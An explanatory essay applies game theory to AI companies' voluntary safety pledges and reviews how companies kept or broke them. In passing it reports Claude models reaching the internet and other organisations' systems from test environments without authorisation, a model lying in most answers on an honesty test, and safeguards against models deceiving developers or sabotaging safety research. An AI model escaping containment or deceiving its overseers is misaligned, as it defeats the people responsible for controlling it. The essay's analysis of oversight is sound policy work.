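# Cheap talk and the credibility of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

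## The pledges and the argument that they are cheap talk

Voluntary safety commitments, or pledges, are public promises by AI companies to test their models, guard them against theft and misuse, and hold them back if they become too dangerous. Governments began collecting these pledges in 2023, when chatbots had just become widely used and hardly any country had laws on advanced AI, and they have continued to do so. The pledges mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

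A company that breaks one of these pledges usually faces no penalty, and outsiders can rarely find out whether it has. Sceptics therefore call the pledges "cheap talk", a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The term has a more precise meaning in game theory than in everyday speech, and whether it applies to the pledges depends on what the companies promised.

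### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to the same eight commitments. According to AP's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), the commitments were meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

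Some of the eight pledges are fairly concrete. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, including biological and cyber risks, which is known as red-teaming. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, to build tools such as watermarks that let people recognise AI-made sound and images, and to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what nobody should use them for.

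The remaining three are looser. The companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, give priority to research on the harms AI may do to society, and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken the last of these. None of the eight commitments had a deadline or a numerical target. Several applied only to models more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023, and the companies meant all eight to last until regulation covering much the same issues came into force.

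### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Ten months later the promises became much more demanding, at least on paper. At a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British government published on 21 May. Signatories from outside the United States included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by February 2025.

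The core of the Seoul text is a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's rules for measuring and responding to severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published one in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed days before the Seoul summit. In a typical framework, the company names the disasters it worries about, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. For each one, it sets a threshold of capability or risk at which its rules require new safeguards or a halt. It tests its models at intervals to see how close they are to these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company has to add the prescribed safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what users can ask, before it goes further.

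The strongest promise in any of the joint pledges also came from Seoul. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can rewrite its framework later. The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

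### The accord of September 2026

The most prominent recent pledge followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By mid-September, several heads of AI companies were saying publicly that development needed to slow down.

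On 29 September 2026, President Trump met industry leaders at the White House, and six of them signed a document with him: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

The document has two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* both give the signed paper's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. The second name can mislead because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term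 for AI in general, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

Under the accord each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
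3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from everybody in the other layers and sees to it that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, and committed to them regardless.

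The accord provides for stronger checks on companies than the Seoul text does. It gives an outside body an ongoing role, which is a form of third-party evaluation, in which a body the company does not control tests a model or the company's conduct. But the accord is weaker on holding models back, because none of the four layers includes a threshold or a duty to do so.

The accord also carries no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

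Supporters disagreed about how much had been achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the document in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other governance questions open.

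Critics focused on what the pact leaves out. The companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

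In early December a White House task force and the companies added deadlines to the accord. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators should be in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027, so the evaluators are due a month before the controls they are supposed to audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the same date for the evaluators. The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 list, because on 1 January a company either has an evaluator or does not. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is unknown what happens to a company that misses a deadline. That article also covers a newer pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed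 after talks convened by King Charles III. It is also unclear whether those principles are binding.

### Claims and promises

Companies make two kinds of statements about safety that are easy to confuse: claims about what they have done, such as "Outside experts tested this model before we released it," and promises about what they will do, such as "Outside experts will test our models before we release them."

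A claim is true or false on the day the company makes it. The evidence already exists in test logs, contracts or emails, even if the public never sees it. So a claim fails if it is false or too vague for any evidence to settle.

When a company makes a promise, there is no fact to check yet. Its directors may sincerely intend to keep the promise but break it months later because a rival has released a better model or investors have lost patience. Another company's directors may never have intended to keep it. Outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart at signing, and a full search of both companies' files might not distinguish them, since even sincere directors do not know what they will do under pressure. A company can also rewrite a promise before it falls due, which does not clearly count as keeping or breaking it.

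Another difficulty with the Seoul promise to stop is that it applies only when a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards fall short. Until then, a company that would stop behaves the same way as one that would carry on, so years without a violation are weak evidence that a company would keep the promise. The accord, by contrast, requires every company to hire an auditor by a fixed date.

Many pledges combine a promise with a factual claim. A company that promises to publish test results keeps its promise by publishing them, but the results it reports may still be wrong.

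### The argument in four premises

Cheap talk is a message that binds nobody, that the receiver cannot check, and that the sender loses nothing by sending. The sender can send it as easily when it is false as when it is true, so the message alone proves nothing.

Applied to the pledges, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. A pledge costs little to make, whatever the company intends.
2. Keeping it may cost a great deal while rivals carry on.
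3. Outsiders cannot reliably see whether the company keeps it.
4. Nobody imposes a loss on the company larger than its gain from breaking the pledge.

**Therefore:** a pledge does not help outsiders tell a company that will keep it from one that will not.

The important words in the first premise are "whatever the company intends". Signing a pledge at the White House takes little effort, earns a company some goodwill, and perhaps delays legislation a little. A company that plans to ignore the pledge gets the same goodwill for the same effort.

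The second premise is about competition. If a company holds back a new model for six months because it has crossed a threshold, its rivals go on selling theirs, and customers, staff and investors may move to them. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe this problem two weeks before the accord. Any leading company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump made that difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both heading for what could be record stock-market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its own. The companies' proposals for slowing down therefore relied on everyone doing so together, with some help from government.

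Outsiders have a limited view of the tests because the company runs them internally, on models that the public may not know exist, and decides what to publish. Trump made a similar point when defending self-policing. Duball quotes him telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

The last premise covers fines and any losses from customers leaving, employees resigning or investors selling. The sceptic has to hold that, in the cases that matter, these losses add up to less than the company gains by going ahead. The third and fourth premises are also connected, since even a ruinous penalty does not deter a company that expects to go unnoticed.

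If this is right, an outsider can't tell from the list of signatories which companies take the danger seriously. Those that do will sign because they already intend to do what they promise. The others will sign too, because signing takes little effort and they can break the promise if keeping it becomes a burden, probably without being noticed and in any case without losing much.

Some invented numbers make this exact. Suppose a government believes that three in ten AI companies would really hold back a dangerous model at heavy cost to themselves. It offers all of them a pledge to do so. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a company which signs is one of the keepers is

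P(keeper | signs) = P(signs | keeper) × 0.3 / [P(signs | keeper) × 0.3 + P(signs | breaker) × 0.7]

If keepers and breakers are equally likely to sign, those terms cancel and the answer is 0.3, the same as what the government believed before it asked. If every keeper signed but only one breaker in ten did, the answer would be 0.3 / 0.37, or about 81 percent, and the signature would be strong evidence that the signer is a keeper. The four premises together are meant to show that breakers sign as readily as keepers do, as in the first case.

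The argument is that a government, a customer or a rival cannot tell from a company's signature whether the company meant what it signed. This could be true even if every signatory of all three documents was sincere.

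## When a costless promise can be believed

A costless message can be informative if the speaker would be worse off when listeners believe something false. The four-premise argument's inference that a costless message proves nothing therefore does not always hold. Game theorists have studied this inference since the early 1980s.

### Claims about how safe a model is

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In an AI version of it, a company knows how safe its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator hears what the company says, estimates the model's safety and sets restrictions to match. The regulator wants the estimate to be right, but the company wants it to be too high by a fixed amount b, the company's bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between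 the estimate and the one that side wants.

If b is 0.1, a company whose model scores 0.5 would like the regulator to believe it scores 0.6. The company would not want the regulator to believe it scores 0.9, perhaps because the regulator would then allow uses in which the model would fail and the company would be blamed.

The company can't credibly report an exact number. If the regulator took reports at face value, the company at 0.5 would say 0.6, and if the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the company would say 0.7. But as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*, a message can be meaningful without being precise. Vague messages can be credible because they don't let the company exaggerate by a small amount.

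Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at x. On hearing "low", the regulator's best estimate is the middle of the range from 0 to x, which is x/2. On hearing "high", it is (1 + x)/2. A company whose model scores exactly x has to be indifferent between the two messages, or companies just to one side of it would switch. That company would like an estimate of x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between the two estimates:

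x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = ¼ + x/2

x = ½ − 2b

At b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3. The regulator's estimate is 0.15 if a company says its model is below the cut-off and 0.65 if it says the model is above it. A company at 0.2 would like the regulator to believe 0.3. It admits that its model is below the cut-off, because lying would move the estimate to 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

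A smaller bias lets the company make finer distinctions. According to Jiang's *Module 4* (2025), a set of Duke University course slides, N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At most two messages are possible at b = 0.1, and seven at b = 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, the cut-off is zero or below, so nothing the company says is informative.

Even if the company's bias is small, the regulator might ignore everything it says. The company would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, and the regulator would be right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it an absurd prediction when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. People usually start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would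 want them believed.

A small b in Crawford and Sobel's analysis would describe a company that wants a somewhat flattering estimate of its model's safety. But an AI company waiting for permission to release a model may want approval however dangerous the model is. In that case, no claim it makes about overall safety can be informative.

A company's claims may still be credible when the regulator worries about more than one risk. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy either one. The seller can credibly say which is better because he doesn't care which one the buyer chooses, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company might credibly say that its model is riskier in biology than in hacking, provided that it doesn't mind which of the two the regulator worries about. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust. If the company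 minded even slightly, it might answer according to that preference instead of the facts.

### Promises between rivals

Unlike a claim, a promise can change what the speaker wants to do, because a listener who believes it may act differently. Farrell and Rabin use two tests. A promise is self-committing if the speaker will want to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker intends to keep it. "I'm off to the Italian place," said to a friend who wants to eat with you, passes both tests.

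In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann devised a game in which a promise passes only one of these tests. Farrell and Rabin tell it as a story about two hunters. In the version here, two AI companies each choose to be careful or fast, and each cell of the table gives the company's payoff followed by its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
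| Company is careful | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Company is fast | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A promise to be careful is self-committing because, if the rival believes it and is careful too, the company gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. But a company that secretly plans to be fast also wants the rival to believe the promise, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of company make the same promise, so Aumann concluded that the rival learns nothing from it about what the company will do.

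The rival gets a payoff of 0 if it is careful while the company moves fast, so being careful is worth the risk only if the rival is more than 7/8 sure that the company will be careful too.

Joseph Farrell had replied to Aumann's argument in 1988, in a passage quoted by Charness (2000) in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Farrell thought the order of events mattered. The objection is compelling if a company decides what to do before it makes its promise, but less clearly so if it promises first, because a company that expects its rival to believe the promise then has a reason to keep it. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help a good deal in practice.

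Charness tested this on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums with anonymous partners. With payoffs in Aumann's proportions, both players cooperated in 86 percent of cases when one of them could first send a written message, and in 17 percent when neither could. Farrell also seems to have been right about the order. In a slightly gentler version of the game, cooperation reached 88 percent when senders wrote the message before choosing, but only 38 percent when they chose first.

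Clark, Kay and Sefton, however, found in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that agreements were fragile in games of this kind. According to Charness, when both of their players said they would cooperate, only about half of their subsequent choices were cooperative. Charness reran their game with messages from only one side and got 84 percent, but could not fully explain the difference. Students playing for about ten dollars may also be a poor guide to companies with billions at stake. Still, the experiments suggest that it matters when a company made its decision. A company that signs a pledge after scheduling its next release is in the same position as the students who chose before sending their messages.

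### How large a penalty has to be

If the payoff for being fast against a careful rival rises from 8 to 10, being fast is better whatever the rival does. It yields 10 instead of 9 against a careful rival, and 7 instead of 0 against a fast one. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. A promise to be careful now fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate and about one in ten of those kept the promise.

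A penalty can repair this. Let F be the expected penalty, meaning the loss a company suffers if somebody catches it breaking its promise, multiplied by the chance that somebody does. Keeping the promise then pays under these conditions:

- If the rival is careful, 9 must exceed 10 − F, so F must be above 1.
- If the rival is fast, 0 must exceed 7 − F, so F must be above 7.

A promise made alone is harder to keep than a mutual one. When both companies have promised and both face the penalty, an expected penalty above 1 makes it worthwhile for each to keep its word as long as the other does. A company that promises alone, as Anthropic did with a pause promise it later dropped, faces a rival that has promised nothing and goes fast, so staying careful is worthwhile only if the expected penalty is above 7.

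When the penalty F is between 1 and 7, the companies are again in a game like Aumann's, where both keeping and both breaking the promise are stable. A company does better by keeping its promise if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above (7 − F)/6. That threshold is five-sixths when F is 2 and one-half when F is 4. So a modest penalty can help by reducing how much the companies need to trust each other, even if it is too small to make a company keep its promise when its rival cheats.

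For a promise to hold, a company must stand to lose more if caught when breaches are harder to detect. If outsiders catch one breach in ten, that loss must exceed 10 for a mutual promise and 70 for a promise made alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, is closer to Aumann's game than to the prisoner's dilemma, because the dangers make mutual restraint much the better outcome for both. On that view, states could cooperate even if checks on compliance were far from perfect. The argument applies to companies only if their directors believe that racing endangers their own firm. Directors who believe this may value a win at less than 9, in which case they need no penalty to stay careful when their rival is careful. Directors who think the danger is remote, or expect others to bear it, still face the prisoner's dilemma.

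### Costly signals

A company can also try to prove its sincerity in advance with a costly signal, an act that costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. Suppose trust is worth 5 to any company, and a company can earn it by letting an outside evaluator read all its test records. This costs a sincere company 2 in staff time and lost secrecy. It costs an insincere one 8, because the evaluator would probably find the broken promises, so only the sincere company agrees. A donation of 2 to safety research would not prove sincerity, because both kinds of company would give 2 to gain trust worth 5.

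CSET (2023), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition in *Decoding Intentions*. It counts any statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down, and it distinguishes four ways of doing this:

- Tying one's hands means committing in front of an audience. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models.
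- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start, such as licensing requirements for algorithms or large investments in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example.

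CSET applies these ideas to military AI, to governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties, and to how private companies develop and release large language models.

Commitments that tie a company's hands can include the pledges that sceptics call cheap talk. A pledge to test models ties a company's hands only if someone will penalise the company for backing down, and the sceptics' fourth premise is that no one will. A televised signing ceremony attracts an audience, but the audience still has to notice a breach and care about it. A sunk cost, such as an expensive testing lab, shows that a company can test its models, but the company may still ignore the results. The lab is good evidence of sincerity only if building it would waste money for a company that planned to ignore them.

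Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and companies can make such statements without changing much. Costly signals, on the other hand, may leave a company unable to compete. CSET adds that openness can conflict with privacy and security, and that companies and the governments watching them may judge a signal's costs differently.

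### Commitments and warnings in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that are free to commit or not, but face a sanction if they commit and cheat. Despite its title, the paper therefore does not endorse pledges like those in the White House list.

Two developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. At each step a developer can work safely, which costs something, or unsafely, which is free and in the main example one and a half times as fast. Unsafe work carries a risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. At that speed, the risk of disaster divides the race into three zones:

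- Below about 33 percent, unsafe work is better for the developers as a group, and they choose it.
- From about 33 to 78 percent, they would be better off as a group if all worked safely, but competition drives them to work unsafely.
- Above about 78 percent, they choose safety without any outside pressure.

Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race, and worked out which strategies would spread among 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Some developers refuse to commit, some commit and cheat, and some keep their commitment and punish partners who cheat, which slows those partners down. Developers who keep their commitments work safely only with partners who have also committed, so a developer who refuses to commit has no safe partner to exploit.

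Han and colleagues call sanctioning essential. In the lower part of the middle zone, developers who keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate. In the low-risk zone, developers who refuse to commit dominate, and nobody punishes them. A rule that punished all unsafe work could suppress it there too. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Sanctions from an outside institution give similar results, though weaker sanctions do less in the middle zone.

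Two assumptions limit how far this applies to AI companies. The first is that developers can see whether their partner cheated, which the sceptics' third premise denies. The second is that a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk, so "better for the group" leaves out the public, who would see a 30 percent risk very differently.

Companies may also disbelieve each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, models two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that reports danger might be sincere or might be exaggerating to slow its rival. This resembles Crawford and Sobel's problem with the bias reversed, since the sender now gains if the listener overestimates the danger.

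In the model, labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence can also make its rival trust shared evidence less. Warnings are most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself, which is also when it needs them less.

### Repeated play and reputation

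So far each company has chosen once. If the same companies meet again and again, each can threaten to stop being careful as soon as the other does. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with no penalty. A company that breaks its promise gains 1, getting 10 instead of 9, until its rival notices. After that both go fast and it gets 7 instead of 9, a loss of 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, keeping the promise pays when

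d^k ≥ 1/3

where k is the number of rounds the rival takes to notice. If the rival notices after one round, d needs to be only a third, so even an impatient company would keep its word. If the rival needs four rounds, d has to be at least 0.76.

Farrell and Rabin discuss the same mechanism in price-fixing, where two firms agree to cut output and each threatens to resume competing if the other cheats. An invitation to collude is self-committing, but a firm that means to cheat would send it too. Farrell and Rabin still doubt that such talk is harmless, and note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices.

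*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies the theory of repeated games to AI development. Two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies race when this risk is low, but racing cannot last when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the threat of a future race can help keep the companies slow now. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

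More openness does not always help, though. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which two companies are unsure whether to trust each other to stop. With low trust, they always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first make matters worse because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

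Threats of this kind work only if rivals can see a breach quickly and retaliate, and if both sides care about their future dealings with each other. The second condition is less likely to hold when a company expects its next model to give it a decisive lead, because it then has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards.

Reputation can restrain a company because customers, staff, investors and governments watch whether it keeps its promises and decide how far to trust it next time. This works only if they learn of breaches and trace them to the right company, and if the company values their trust more than what it would gain by cheating.

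The promises that outsiders watch must also be hard enough that some companies break them. In the earlier example, the government thinks three in ten companies are keepers. If the others keep any given promise half the time, then after a company has kept three promises, the government should raise its estimate that the company is a keeper from 30 to about 77 percent. If every company would have kept those promises, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a company's record on red-teaming or watermarks about whether it would hold back a model worth billions.

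## What companies did after they pledged

Researchers have mostly measured compliance with the easier promises, those a company could keep without holding back a product. The evidence on the harder ones is a handful of cases, mostly from 2026, and companies and their critics disagree about how to interpret several of them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all sixteen signatories on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest, and attributed much of the disagreement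 to the pledges' vague wording.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13. The average score was 54 percent. The average for the promise to protect model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security private. The 17 percent score therefore does not mean that companies left their weights unprotected. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

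The method can also score companies too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The average score for watermarking was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

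A company that stays silent breaks the public reporting pledge, so the scores for this pledge come closer to measuring conduct. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, and fifteen described uses to avoid. But even OpenAI missed two of the seven reporting indicators, those covering its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so its results can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges simply fitted the first group's business practices better.

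### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise is much easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

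Six companies had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks.

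Three of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had frameworks before they signed, so the Seoul pledge can have prompted at most nine frameworks. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI, one of those nine companies, met the February 2025 deadline with a draft that was largely placeholders and published a fuller version six months later. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and has accused several companies of breaking them.

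Publishing a document takes little effort, and anyone can see whether a company has done it. The sceptics' third premise, that outsiders can't observe breaches, is therefore false for this promise. Even so, nearly a third of the signatories did not keep it.

### Where the rules gave way

Companies that did publish frameworks have since run into trouble with them in different ways.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework requires at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The dispute was about what the framework's rule on these safeguards meant. The accusation mattered legally because California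 had begun requiring large AI companies to follow their own frameworks.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it needed these safeguards only for a model that could also work alone over long periods. OpenAI's tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

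The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives some support to the company's reading. It lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. But OpenAI has to establish that inability, which is difficult without a good test. As Gallagher notes, no independent body could settle the matter before the launch. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) raised the same issue in July, when they questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards against misalignment for models used widely inside the company.

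In its August 2025 framework, xAI made an unusually clear commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time.

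The xAI case is easier to judge than OpenAI's because xAI's rule set a numerical limit. An exemption for coding models would have been credible if xAI had written it into the framework a week earlier. Outsiders can infer very little about what the company will release from a limit it can waive by reclassifying the product.

**A promise that the company rewrote.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Gallagher gives the reasons of two people at the company:

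- Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".
- Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing some thresholds would have forced a slowdown, with devastating commercial effects, while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but said that the pressure was real.

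The payoff example predicts Kaplan's reason for a company that promises alone. Karnofsky's reason concerns the tests as well as the pause. If finding a dangerous capability means stopping, the people who run the tests have a strong reason not to find one. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the promise increased the bias in the company's claims about its models. A weaker promise might therefore lead to more honest testing.

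Critics reply that this was foreseeable. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher accepts much of Anthropic's diagnosis, saying the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but concludes that the remedy is substantive standards for every company.

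Kaplan's reason seems to leave little of the original promise. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause matters most when competitors do not pause. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up the promise in public, while a company that intended to cheat could have kept it on paper and quietly passed its own models.

OpenAI had already included an exception in the April 2025 version of its framework. The company may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or developed a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

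This is more candid than an unconditional promise that the company would later abandon, and OpenAI must announce any change publicly. But OpenAI judges whether the first condition holds, and the last one requires little. If the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with slightly stronger ones.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, produced the broadest assessment of recent conduct. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. Some of the results are below.

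| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
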